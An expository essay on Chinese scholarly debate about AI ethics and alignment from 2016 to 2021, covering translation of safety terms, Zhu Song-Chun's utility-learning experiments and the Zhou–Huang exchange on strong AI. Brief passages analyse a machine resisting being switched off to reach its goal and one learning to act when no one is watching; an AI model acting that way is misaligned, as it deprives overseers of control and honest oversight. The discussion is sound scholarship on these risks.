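# Chinese academic thought on AI ethics from 2016 to 2021 and its relation to AI alignment

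## The Chinese debate on AI ethics from 2016 to 2021: background and vocabulary

Between 2016 and 2021, scientists and philosophers in China publicly debated the future of artificial intelligence (AI), including whether anyone should build machines as capable as people, how people could control them, and whether a machine could acquire human values. In the same years, a few laboratories, universities and institutes, most of them American or British, were working in English on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want it to. The two discussions overlapped, and Chinese authors read the Western books, but they wrote for different readers and in a vocabulary that has no word-for-word match in English.

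### From AlphaGo to the national plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 an upgraded AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, in all three games.

The subject had already reached Chinese readers by 2015, when *Superintelligence* came out in Chinese. In it, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines far cleverer than people could end up deciding humanity's fate. That year Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, also published an article on a coming "superbrain", as the newsletter Logogram recounts in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, on possible futures with AI, came out in Chinese in 2018. *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist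 Stuart Russell argues for machines that stay uncertain about what people want, followed in 2020.

In late April 2017, the British physicist Stephen Hawking spoke by video to GMIC, a technology conference in Beijing. In *让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* ("Making AI benefit humanity and the home it depends on"), Hawking (2017) listed self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs as short-term worries. His long-term worry was that people might lose control of superintelligent systems that do not act as humans wish. He added that existing tools, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewards), could not solve this "control problem".

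Eight questions followed, most of them from Chinese technology executives, investors and internet users, and none was about losing control of AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee came closest. He remarked that restraining people is harder than restraining AI, then asked how to rein in the big internet companies. Others asked about the soul, aliens and which books to read. Eight questions to a celebrity are weak evidence of what an industry thinks, but a feature in a Chinese science journal that July describes similar views. Zhu Yehua (2017), in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Will AI threaten humanity? Two poles of opinion"), put Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk at the alarmed pole. Lee was also worried, but about economic imbalance and shifts in world power. All the scientists from Chinese institutions whom Zhu quoted were calm. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University thought human-level machines were still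 very far off, and Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described AI as a new kind of tool.

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set targets in three steps, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. China was to keep level with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan also called for the first ethical norms in some areas by 2020 and the beginnings of a system of laws and ethical norms by 2025.

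In its 2017 AI development plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*), the State Council named several dangers, among them changes in employment, violations of privacy and shocks to law and social ethics. It did not describe machines escaping human control, though it called for international study of "robot alienation", a phrase it left unexplained. The Chinese text's very long list of research topics includes mathematical models and theory for "general AI" (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the Chinese equivalent of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of tasks humans can. The government had thus made AGI a research topic without listing its particular dangers among the risks, and this omission left scholars something to debate. Official bodies returned to ethics in 2019, with the Beijing AI Principles and a set of national governance principles, and in September 2021, with national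 ethical norms.

### Who took part

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is the state's main organisation for research in the natural sciences and runs more than a hundred institutes. Its Institute of Automation in Beijing works on AI, robotics and brain-inspired computing. Zeng Yi works there and built a research group on AI ethics. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is the counterpart for the humanities and social sciences and also advises the government. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang works at its Institute of Philosophy.

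Peking University and Tsinghua University, neighbours in north-west Beijing, are the country's two leading universities and trained much of its AI elite. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed non-profit research organisation founded in 2018, draws on both. According to Logogram, it was among the first in China to develop large language models. Some researchers held posts at more than one of these institutions. Huang Tiejun, for example, was a professor at Peking University while leading BAAI. Others worked outside Beijing. Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning specialist, taught at Nanjing University, and Zhu Song-Chun was still at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2017.

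Two professional societies gave computer scientists a place to write about topics beyond their research results. The China Computer Federation (CCF) publishes a members' magazine that carries essays and polemics alongside technical surveys. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) organises conferences and set up its own ethics committee between 2016 and 2021. Philosophers had a newer meeting place, a research centre that the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, opened at Peking University in 2018. Scholars of Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought met AI researchers there.

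### Strong AI

*Qiang rengong zhineng* ("strong AI") was the usual Chinese term at the time for AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all tasks. Deng Zhidong used it this way in 2016, when he told the journal Zhu wrote for that AlphaGo was a triumph of "weak AI", meaning AI for a single field or application.

Some authors reserve the term "strong AI" for a machine that is also conscious. Their usage is closer to that of the American philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. A program that could do any office job as well as a person, but was not conscious, would pass Deng's test for office work and fail the stricter one. Two people who disagree about whether strong AI is possible, or should exist, may therefore have different machines in mind.

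### *Anquan*: safety or security

*Anquan* covers both safety (no accidents) and security (no attacks). *Anquan chukou* on a sign means an emergency exit; *guojia anquan* is national security. Chinese readers take the sense from the context, but an English translator has to pick a word. The 2017 plan exists in two English versions, DigiChina's and one by the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The translators often picked differently:

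| Chinese text of the plan | DigiChina | Foundation for Law and International Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全评估和管控能力 | "AI security assessment and control capabilities" | "artificial intelligence safety assessment and control capabilities" |
| 应用上安全可控 | "applications are secure and controllable" | "the application is safe and controllable" |
| 人工智能发展规制在安全可控范围内 | AI development within "the sphere of secure and controllable" | "the development of AI is safe" |
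| 安全、可靠、可控发展 | "safe, reliable, and controllable development" | "safe, reliable and controllable development" |

The first row is a target for 2025. DigiChina's English suggests defence against hackers and foreign powers, while the other version suggests testing a system before it hurts someone. The Chinese allows both readings, and the context does not settle which is meant, since the part of the plan on supervision opens with national security and state secrets and goes on to tests for uncertainty and interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its results). DigiChina's translators were not consistent either, as the last row shows. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the national governance principles, issued two years after the plan, gives both meanings, with AI that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

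The word *anquan* can be used very broadly. In 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, wrote a white paper on AI *anquan*. The risks it lists range from defective algorithms and unemployment to threats against the political system, according to the excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). It also counts censorship and the monitoring of public opinion among the useful *anquan* applications of AI. Only a small part of this is what an alignment researcher would call safety. The choice between "AI safety" and "AI security" in an English version of a Chinese document therefore does not show whether its authors had runaway machines in mind.

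### *Kekong* and harmony

*Kekong* means "controllable" but doesn't specify who controls what, so a Chinese author who asks for controllable AI may mean any of three things. In the white paper on *anquan*, "secure and controllable" describes sensors, chips and basic algorithms that China can develop for itself, so that foreign suppliers have no "stranglehold" on it. In the governance principles of 2019, controllability is a property of a well-made system, like transparency and reliability. The Chinese version of Hawking's call for researchers to create "AI that can be controlled" also uses *kekong*, but there the concern is AI that might escape human control altogether.

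Harmony, *he*, is an older word. In Confucian thought it is an order in which different parties fit together without becoming the same. A classical chronicle, the *Zuo zhuan*, compares it to a soup in which the cook balances fish or meat with vinegar, salt and plums, since nobody would eat water seasoned with water. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) lists "harmony and friendliness" first and calls on developers to promote harmony between humans and machines (*renji hexie*). A reader who knows the tradition can take this as a claim about how different kinds of beings should live together. But "harmonious society" had also been a Communist Party slogan since the mid-2000s, and in an official text the word may be little more than a conventional phrase. Which sense is meant can only be judged from how an author goes on to use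 the word.

### A missing word: *duiqi*

The current Chinese word for alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), literally "to line up". It was standard by 2024, when Ji, Qiu and colleagues used it for the whole field in *对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*. Xia Yonghong, in *人工智能伦理治理范式* ("The paradigm of ethical governance of AI"), treats "value alignment" (*jiazhi duiqi*) as established and argues for replacing it with "value symbiosis".

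Earlier texts do not use it. The *Asilomar AI Principles*, drawn up by researchers at a Californian conference in 2017, include a principle headed "Value Alignment". A bilingual version from Shanghai Jiao Tong University translates the heading as *jiazhi guishu*, roughly "value belonging", and the text below it calls for the goals of AI to be "consistent with" human values. Chinese institutions used similar phrases. A 2018 white paper on AI standards states that a system's design goals must be consistent with the interests and ethics of most humans, because its later decisions may have consequences its makers cannot foresee (wording from DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018).

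These few documents can't establish how often the word was used, but they fit the common view that *duiqi* was rare in this sense before 2022 and spread with the chatbots that came after. They also show that the idea was around before the word. A literature search using today's terms will therefore find recent statements far more easily than the essays of 2016 to 2021. Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched this way for *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, with *duiqi* among their keywords.

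### Control, value loading and long-term risk

Control means keeping the ability to limit, correct or stop an AI system. The simplest example is the off switch. Hawking mentioned a report to the European Parliament that recommended one for every robot. A switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the machine cannot prevent them from using it.

Value loading, a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, means getting human values into a machine so that it acts on them by itself. For example, if a patient asks a care robot for another dose of painkillers soon after the last, a robot with the right values would hold back and call a nurse, even if its makers had never written a rule for that case. Value loading doesn't require a person ready to shut the machine off, but it works only if the values are right. Alignment researchers usually have something like value loading in mind,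 though many also work on control as a safeguard in case the loading fails.

Long-term risk is harm, up to human extinction, from future AI that is far more capable than today's. Hawking gave the standard example, an AI that redesigns itself faster and faster until slow-evolving humans can no longer compete, and that develops a will in conflict with theirs. Chinese policy texts can use "long term" in a different sense. In its 2017 plan, the State Council told officials to watch employment in the near term and the effects on social ethics in the long term.

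### Reading public statements

All of these scholars published in a one-party state. As Logogram explains, prudent scholars in China do not contradict settled policy, and prominent ones occasionally repeat a message on instruction. On questions the leadership has not settled, academics have considerable freedom, so what they say is some evidence of what they think.

By the summer of 2017, the Chinese government had decided that China would develop AI quickly and keep it *anquan* (safe) and *kekong* (controllable). The State Council also planned "public opinion guidance" to make support for the healthy development of AI a consensus throughout society. Readers can therefore infer little about an author's own views from praise for the national programme, use of the phrase "safe and controllable", or the absence of a call to halt the programme. But the government had taken no clear position on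 whether anyone should build a machine with a mind of its own, and in 2018 Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun could publish opposite answers to that question.

Logogram finds it unlikely that the three Chinese scientists it covers talk about AI risk for show, since they made most of their statements in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and often to audiences with no foreigners. Foreign readers sometimes suspect this of Chinese statements on AI risk generally, but more ordinary motives are easier to believe. Some experts may want to seem far-sighted, especially those who came to the subject late and have said little of substance. Others have a commercial interest. For example, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China and an early voice on the unreliability of deep learning, is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

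## Zhu Song-Chun, 2017: human values as learned utility functions

In the autumn of 2017 Zhu Song-Chun, a computer vision specialist and then a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), finished an essay of some 40,000 Chinese characters, *浅谈人工智能* (*Qiantan rengong zhineng*, "A brief discussion of AI"). He had given much of the text as a talk at the CAS Institute of Automation that September, and he wrote the essay for graduate students, interested lay readers and journalists. In a chapter on values and ethics, he proposed a method of value loading that involves observing people's choices, inferring what they want, and expressing it as a mathematical function that a machine can use.

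### Hype and doomsday

Zhu complained that publicity and policy had outpaced understanding. Friends kept forwarding him sensational headlines. He had heard two radio presenters say that a Facebook programmer caught two computers talking in their own language, seconds before superintelligence emerged, and saved humanity by unplugging them. He also mocked people for bringing out a physics PhD who studied black holes in the 1970s, and never worked on AI, to predict the end of humanity. He didn't name anyone, but the description fits Hawking, who had addressed the Beijing conference that April.

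Zhu contrasted the headlines with a robotics contest he had watched near Los Angeles in 2015, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Robots drove a car, opened doors and shut valves on a mock disaster site. Zhu was impressed until he learned that students behind the scenes were controlling almost every movement. If they misjudged a distance by a centimetre, the robot's hand missed the door handle. He concluded that robots lacked common sense about physics and people.

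That was a fair description of robots in 2015, but it doesn't rebut Hawking's worry about far more capable future machines. The remark about credentials doesn't rebut it either, since Stuart Russell, a career AI researcher, shared the worry. Zhu's real answer to the danger comes later in the essay and depends on his account of values.

### The crow and the parrot

Zhu's example of real intelligence was a wild crow filmed in a Japanese city. The crow could not crack nuts by dropping them, so it left them on the road for cars to crush. Eating in traffic was dangerous, so it moved to a wire above a pedestrian crossing, dropped its nuts there and walked out to eat when the lights stopped the cars. Nobody had trained it on millions of labelled examples, and Zhu estimated that its brain used at most 0.2 watts. He compared the chatbots of the day to parrots, which can repeat a sentence without connecting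 it to anything in the world.

He called the parrot's approach "big data for small tasks", in which engineers pick one task, such as recognising faces, and fit a model to a huge set of examples. Zhu wanted "small data for big tasks", in which an agent learns many tasks from very little data each. The crow learns less efficiently than it seems to, though, because evolution had already supplied its body, its drives and much of its brain. Zhu acknowledged this and assumed that designers would build similar foundations into an agent. They would then have to specify by hand much of what other systems learn from large datasets.

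Zhu's goal in the essay is crow-like autonomy, not strong AI in either sense of the term, and he looks forward to a society in which people and machines live in harmony. He does not treat consciousness as a requirement. When a listener asked about self-awareness, Zhu divided it into the experience of perceiving, a sense of one's own body, and knowledge of one's own abilities. He thought the second was fairly easy for a robot and the third very hard.

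### From choices to a utility function

Zhu divided AI into six fields: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, robotics, machine learning, and "games and ethics". By "games" he meant game theory, the mathematics of agents who compete and cooperate. He grouped ethics with it because he thought moral norms are equilibria, patterns that people settle into as each responds to the others. Working out an equilibrium requires knowing what each player wants.

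Zhu borrowed the utility function from economics. A utility function U assigns a number to each state of the world, with higher numbers for states that the person prefers. It usually counts both the benefits and the downsides of an action. If people act to raise U, an observer can infer U from their choices. Zhu assumed that the person is not pretending and that their preferences within a given period are not circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. No set of numbers could fit circular preferences. He compared U for consistent preferences to height in a landscape where people move uphill, unlike water, which runs downhill.

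A small example, made up for illustration, shows how the inference works. Suppose a demonstrator takes a crumpled shirt (A), spreads it flat (B), folds in the sleeves (C) and then folds it in half (D). Each step is evidence that the demonstrator prefers the later state, so the learner infers U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(D) > U(C). To find numbers that fit, the learner describes each state by a few features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent, and gives every feature a weight:

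U = w₁ × flat + w₂ × sleeves in + w₃ × halved

The three inequalities hold whenever all three weights are positive. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 would do. But then a shirt folded in half with its sleeves sticking out (E) would score 2, the same as C, and a robot looking at the flat shirt would have no reason to start with the sleeves. The demonstrator could have gone from B to E and went to C instead. That adds a fourth inequality, U(C) > U(E), so w₂ must be larger than w₃. Weights of 1, 2 and 1 satisfy all four:

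| State | Flat | Sleeves in | Halved | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crumpled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: spread flat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E: halved, sleeves out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C: sleeves folded in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D: sleeves in, then halved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The robot can now score a sweater it has never seen, because the weights apply to features rather than to this one shirt. But weights of 10, 20 and 10, or 1, 5 and 1, fit the demonstration just as well. The comparisons rank the states but don't determine how much better one is than another, and a robot needs this information to choose between finishing the folding and answering the door.

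### Experiments on sitting and folding

Zhu placed several kinds of chair in his office and laboratory and counted which ones students chose. Two of his doctoral students, Zhu Yixin and Jiang Chenfanfu, led a full study of such choices, *Inferring Forces and Learning Human Utilities from Videos* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2016). The team scanned rooms in three dimensions, recorded people sitting down, and made a soft virtual body with 14 parts. A physics simulation calculated the force on each part as the body settled onto a chair.

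The learning algorithm scored each way of sitting by the forces on the body, the distance and direction of objects such as a desk, and the effort needed to reach the seat. It assumed the recorded choice was nearly optimal and compared it with more than 4,000 alternatives per scene, in which the virtual body sat or lay in other places and postures. It then searched for weights that ranked the recorded choice above as many alternatives as possible, just as the folder's choice of C over E constrained the weights for the shirt.

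When the system considered only forces, its top-ranked poses included lying on the desk and sitting upside down. Adding the position of the furniture made the poses face the monitor, and adding the effort of getting to each position gave the most natural results. To check the rankings, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues asked only four people to rank the best-scoring poses, then plotted their answers against the system's. The system also mistakenly marked down poses near one chair because the chair had no arms. The person in the demonstration had sat in an armchair, so the system had learned to count pressure on the arms as part of good sitting.

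*Learning Human Utility from Video Demonstrations for Deductive Planning in Robotics* (Shukla, He and colleagues, 2017) splits cloth folding into three parts. A utility function learned from videos explains why someone folds in a certain way, causal knowledge explains how to reach each intermediate state, and motion control determines which motors to move. The robot learned from demonstrations with T-shirts and then proposed plans for clothes it had not seen. A UCLA dissertation, *Utility Learning, Non-Markovian Planning, and Task-Oriented Programming Language*, used the same framework for a chatbot that learned to conduct a dialogue from a few example transcripts.

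Three years after the essay, *Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) gave a mathematical treatment of order. Its learner compares every pair of states in a demonstration, not only neighbours, and is trained to rank the later one higher. The score of a sequence is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Four states make six pairs, so the sequence A, B, C, D has six rising pairs and scores 1. A robot that went through A, C, B, D, undoing the sleeves halfway, would have five rising pairs and one falling pair and would score about 0.67. The reward for reaching a state therefore depends on the states that came before it. A utility based only on the finished square of cloth could not capture this, because a strange sequence of folds can end in the same square.

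In one test, an imaginary newcomer to a tribe watches the chief collect torches, then bamboo, then clay. Xie and colleagues then removed everything in the simulated world that had forced this order. Their system still kept to the order almost perfectly, with a score of 0.96. A system using inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for recovering goals from behaviour, collected the right objects but lost the order. In a cloth simulator, the new method folded shirts and a sweater of different shapes after learning from 15 human demonstrations. Xie and colleagues support this result with pictures but give no success rate. They also made the task easier by giving the system a grammar for describing cloth, a model of how folding changes its shape, and perception without errors.

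### What choices leave out

People often do things they don't care about. Someone folding a shirt may push it to the left of the table to make room, and a learner that treats every step as a preference will infer that shirts belong on the left. *Motion reasoning for goal-based imitation learning*, from the chip company Nvidia, addresses this problem of demonstrators reaching some subgoals unintentionally. It proposes reasoning about which movements the real goal required. The armchair mistake is the same kind of error, and more demonstrations with different chairs would probably fix it.

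Constraints are harder to account for. If a student takes the hard stool because a friend has the armchair, the choice reveals little about which seat the student prefers. The sitting study partly accounts for this by including the effort of reaching a seat, but the learner can only allow for constraints included in its model. Zhu had a better answer for differences between people. Someone with a bad back may really prefer a hard seat, so an unusual choice can be a clue that the person is injured.

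Xie and colleagues treated habit as a value of its own. They argued that people perform weddings and write characters in a set order by convention, and gain "social utility" by conforming. This works well for a household robot, which should probably fold shirts the way the household does, but it gives the robot no way to tell a custom that people cherish from one they would happily drop.

The largest gap is between morality and preferences for comfort or tidiness. Zhu acknowledged this, saying that people's values differ and change and that he was discussing only the most basic ones that everyone shares, such as preferring a tidy room. He expected ethics to emerge at the next stage, when many agents with known utilities compete and cooperate until they settle on norms. The sitting and folding experiments did not test that stage. The equilibrium the agents reach can also be a bad one. Zhu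 cited the old Chinese rule that women must not remarry as a norm that had changed, and a robot that learned its ethics from the equilibrium of that time would have helped to enforce it.

At a DARPA meeting on fears that robots might endanger humanity, Zhu answered with the Chinese character *de* (德, "virtue"). In his reading, its parts show a crossroads, a heart and ten eyes, which together depict a person making an inner choice while others watch and judge. He argued that a robot should likewise simulate an action before taking it, predict how people would react, and go ahead only if they would approve.

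A robot could use the utility function to learn what people want without wanting it for them. The essay's own examples include the ancient strategist Zhuge Liang, who modelled a rival general's mind to outwit him. This rule gives the robot a reason to use its knowledge on people's behalf. But it makes people's reactions the standard, and reactions depend on what people notice. Elsewhere in the essay, Zhu admired a bird that hides its food only when no other animal is looking. Zhu did not discuss the possibility that a machine able to work out what people can see might learn to act when no one is watching.

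### Two-way alignment and BIGAI

Zhu moved to Beijing in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Until then, this line of research was connected to China mainly because the essay was in Chinese and some of the researchers came from China. The sitting study and the 2020 paper came from UCLA, with funding from DARPA and the US Navy's research office.

The essay had already described learning as a conversation in which teacher and student each keep a model of the other's mind. Zhu compared it to marriage, in which a couple either quarrel less as their values converge or divorce. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, including Zhu, 2022) turned this idea into a working system for tasks with several goals of unequal importance. A search robot, for example, might have to weigh speed against thoroughness. The robot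 uses the user's instructions and feedback to infer what they value, and it explains its own decisions. To choose a useful explanation, it simulates what the user is thinking.

In psychological experiments, Yuan and colleagues found that people and robots could reach mutual understanding in real time during complex cooperative tasks. Feedback improves on silent observation because a user who hears that the robot rejected a chair for its missing arms can correct the robot at once. But the method depends on the quality of the feedback. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, a study of how robots should choose their questions, warns that biased answers can lead a robot to cause harm, and describes detecting and correcting this bias as an unsolved problem.

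"Value alignment" also has a narrower meaning here than in most alignment research. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) explains it as a state in which the user understands why the robot acts as it does, and the robot can infer the reasons for the user's actions. Two parties can understand each other and still want different things. The difference between mutual understanding and shared goals hardly matters in a cooperative experiment, because the designers have built the robot to help.

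More recent work from BIGAI still focuses on household tasks. In *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark of everyday chores in which a robot has to respect both a person's preferences and the physical limits of the situation. They argue that finishing a task is not enough, and that a robot should also learn preferences and apply them in later situations. But the institute's position on data is now far from the essay's. Li and colleagues credit large language models, direct successors to the chatbots Zhu had called parrots, with enabling robots to do many tasks that once looked difficult or impossible.

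## Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun, 2018: should strong AI be built?

In January 2018, the magazine of the China Computer Federation printed a two-page essay by Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning specialist at Nanjing University, titled *关于强人工智能* ("On strong AI"). Zhou thought researchers should not try to build strong AI. The February issue carried a two-page reply by Huang Tiejun of Peking University, *也谈强人工智能* ("More on strong AI"). Huang answered that research could not stop at narrow AI. Zhu Song-Chun had dismissed stories about runaway machines a few months earlier, but Zhou and Huang both took the prospect seriously and disagreed about what to do.

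### Two forecasts from 2015

The same magazine had published a more scornful article in June 2015. That February, a Chinese translation of a long post by the American blogger Tim Urban had spread on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Urban compared the birth of a superintelligence to an all-powerful god arriving on Earth, and wondered whether the god would be kind. He drew on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when people would merge with machines and live for ever. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), William Wang (2015), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether the singularity was science or junk.

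Wang applied the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory, an explanation built from facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. He found no mathematics in Kurzweil's theory, no measure anyone could check and no repeatable experiment. He also criticized Kurzweil personally. A search of the papers of AAAI, a leading AI association, found none by Kurzweil. Kurzweil said he took 250 supplements a day to live until the singularity, and he sold longevity products to his followers.

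Wang then described the AI of 2015. Speech recognisers often failed with children, old people and people with strong regional accents, and translation from Chinese into English was mediocre. One of his illustrations shows a text "translated" into English as a server's error message. He wrote that there was "absolutely no need" for people to worry about their safety.

Much of this is fair to Kurzweil, but it has little bearing on the danger, like Zhu's later remark about credentials. The description of current systems was a better argument, though only for the near future. Wang discussed whether machines would outsmart people within ten years and expected more scenes like the botched translation. By the end of that period, in 2025, machine translation from Chinese was routine.

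Huang had made the opposite forecast for the same year. In his 2015 essay on the "super brain", as Logogram recounts, he saw no fundamental barrier to matching the human brain, because engineers could copy it in hardware or simulation. Technology was improving exponentially, he argued, so people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He thought machines could draw on growing stores of data, use components better than neurons, work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve their own design. Huang hoped that a super brain would be less petty than people and that humanity could join it in a grander stage of evolution. He conceded that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen."

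By 2025 machines had advanced much further than Wang expected, but by a different route from Huang's. Huang remarked in 2023 that language models had more general knowledge than any individual. Developers built those models by training them on enormous amounts of text, without needing to copy a brain.

### Zhou's case against strong AI

Zhou had given *People's Daily* a milder version of his view in November 2017. In the English text, Nanjing University's *Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most scientists work on weak AI. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) attributes the same view to him in early 2017. Zhou told the newspaper that AI research had never been intended to threaten or replace human workers, but he did not say whether anyone should attempt strong AI.

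The essay added the verdict. It also used the stricter sense of the term, a machine with a mind and consciousness that acts on its own intentions. Zhou's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. The recent successes of AI came from research on weak AI.
2. Mainstream research does not aim at strong AI, and improving today's techniques will not produce it automatically.
3. A machine with human-level intelligence and a mind of its own would have no reason to accept a life of serving people.
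4. Such a machine could therefore endanger humanity.
5. Serious researchers should leave strong AI alone, even if it is possible.

Zhou's first two steps were meant to calm the public, since they imply that nobody is close to building the machine people fear. His conclusion that strong AI should not be built comes from the third and fourth steps. The second step makes that conclusion easier to accept, because it implies that researchers can keep improving translation and fault detection without creating a machine with a will. But if weak AI can gradually become strong AI, a researcher could follow Zhou's rule and still help build what he warned against.

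Other Chinese researchers shared his confidence. In *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"* (2021), Liu Bin of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, treats the two as separate paradigms and asks what weak AI is good for if it never becomes strong AI. Large language models have since made the separation hard to maintain, because they grew out of the machine learning that Zhou classed as weak AI, yet one model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. Whether any machine is conscious remains open, so Zhou could still say that strong AI in his sense has not arrived, but a laboratory that wanted to follow his advice would no longer know which experiments to avoid.

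The third step also relies too heavily on consciousness. People resent servitude because evolution gave them drives of their own, but a designer might build a conscious machine that liked helping. An unconscious machine might still resist its owners. If being switched off would prevent it from reaching a goal, it has a reason to stop them from switching it off. Russell and Nick Bostrom had both made this point in English before 2018, and it supports Zhou's conclusion better than his own premise does.

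### Huang's reply

Huang had already argued that there was a practical route to strong AI. In a 2017 paper, *Imitating the brain with neurocomputer*, he wrote that engineers should build general intelligence first and explain it later, because understanding the brain is one of the hardest problems people have ever faced. Most researchers, he said, assume they must understand intelligence before they can build it. He proposed making devices that behave like neurons and synapses, connecting them as the brain does, giving the result senses and a body, and training it.

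Both men liked to illustrate their views with the aeroplane. Zhou told *People's Daily* that aerodynamic research had made it possible, and that it was useful even though it flew higher and farther than a bird but was less agile and could not give birth to little planes. Huang counted the first aeroplane as a case where imitation succeeded before theory. The history partly supports both men. The Wright brothers flew decades before anyone had a full theory of flight, but they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and did not build a machine that flapped.

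Huang argued, roughly, that strong AI is possible because the brain is a physical system and people can copy physical systems. He added that intelligence has evolved from simple animals to humans and will keep evolving even if some researchers decline to take part. He concluded that research cannot stop at narrow AI.

Huang's "cannot" may be a prediction that somebody will carry on whatever Zhou advises, or a judgement that stopping would be wrong. His argument from evolution supports at most the prediction. The judgement needs another premise, such as the hope in his 2015 essay that the super brain would be a worthy successor. Readers who would rather not have a successor can accept all his science and still agree with Zhou.

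The prediction had some support even in 2017. That May, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence co-hosted a national conference in Beijing that included a panel on the road to general AI, with Huang as a panellist, according to Huodongjia's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017) ("A war of words at GAITC 2017"). The moderator, Shan Shiguang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked whether to stick with deep learning and big data or look for another way. The main professional society evidently considered general AI a respectable enough goal to discuss how to reach it, though one panel doesn't amount to a research programme.

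### If others will build it anyway

The strength of the obvious objection to Zhou, that his restraint achieves nothing if a rival goes ahead, depends on what the machine would do. Suppose, for illustration, that one laboratory building strong AI runs a 10% risk of a catastrophe that spares nobody. If a second laboratory also builds it, with the same independent risk, the chance that at least one of them causes the catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, so the second laboratory adds nine percentage points to everyone's risk, including its own.

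On Zhou's assumptions, a second laboratory would gain nothing by building strong AI, since a machine with its own will serves no one. It should stay out even if the first laboratory refuses to stop. If the machine would probably obey its owner, the gain could be enormous, and staying out would hand power to the rival. "Others will build it" is therefore a good reply to Zhou only from someone who already rejects his third step. The one exception is that a more careful laboratory might get there first and so replace, say, a 10% risk with a 5% one. Some companies that call strong AI dangerous give this reason for building it. The argument works only if the careful laboratory really is more careful and its entry doesn't make the others hurry.

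Zhou's rule would not stop a rival from building strong AI, and a moral appeal to researchers is a weak way to do so. According to *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?*, Li Qingcheng of Nankai University, who translated Kurzweil's book on the singularity into Chinese, thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were an unreliable way to bind robots and wanted constraints on the people who make them. In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on the risks of AI"), Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concluded that existing governance could hardly contain the growing risks of future AI and called for a research field devoted to them. He cited ethical rules that fail to bind, companies that fail to govern themselves, technological terrorism, and a culture of innovation that recognises no forbidden zones.

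Huang's claim that nothing can stop the process is also too strong. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in China that he had helped to create the first gene-edited babies. Chinese scientists condemned him, a court sent him to prison, and no wave of imitators followed, so the taboo held even after he broke it. Strong AI would be harder to stop, because it promises far more money and power than editing embryos, and much of the work looks like ordinary computer science until late in development. But even if a ban can't last forever, a delay may be worthwhile if people use it to learn how to control the machine. If strong AI will come eventually, people have a reason to prepare for it, but that doesn't justify building it sooner.

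### Zhang Bo on intelligence and control

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University doubted that a machine could be both fully intelligent and fully controlled. In a remark quoted by Logogram, he said that people who want machines to become intelligent "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and must allow them some freedom and initiative. A care robot that waits for an order before every movement is no use to a patient who has just fallen, but one that decides for itself how to help may lift the patient the wrong way.

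The conflict is real but partial. A taxi passenger leaves the lanes and turns to the driver but still chooses the destination and can ask to get out. It is harder to say whether this division of control would survive if the driver were much cleverer than the passenger. Zhang thought it would not. He said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should face restrictions. He also warned of catastrophe if AI developed "subjective consciousness", a position close to Zhou's.

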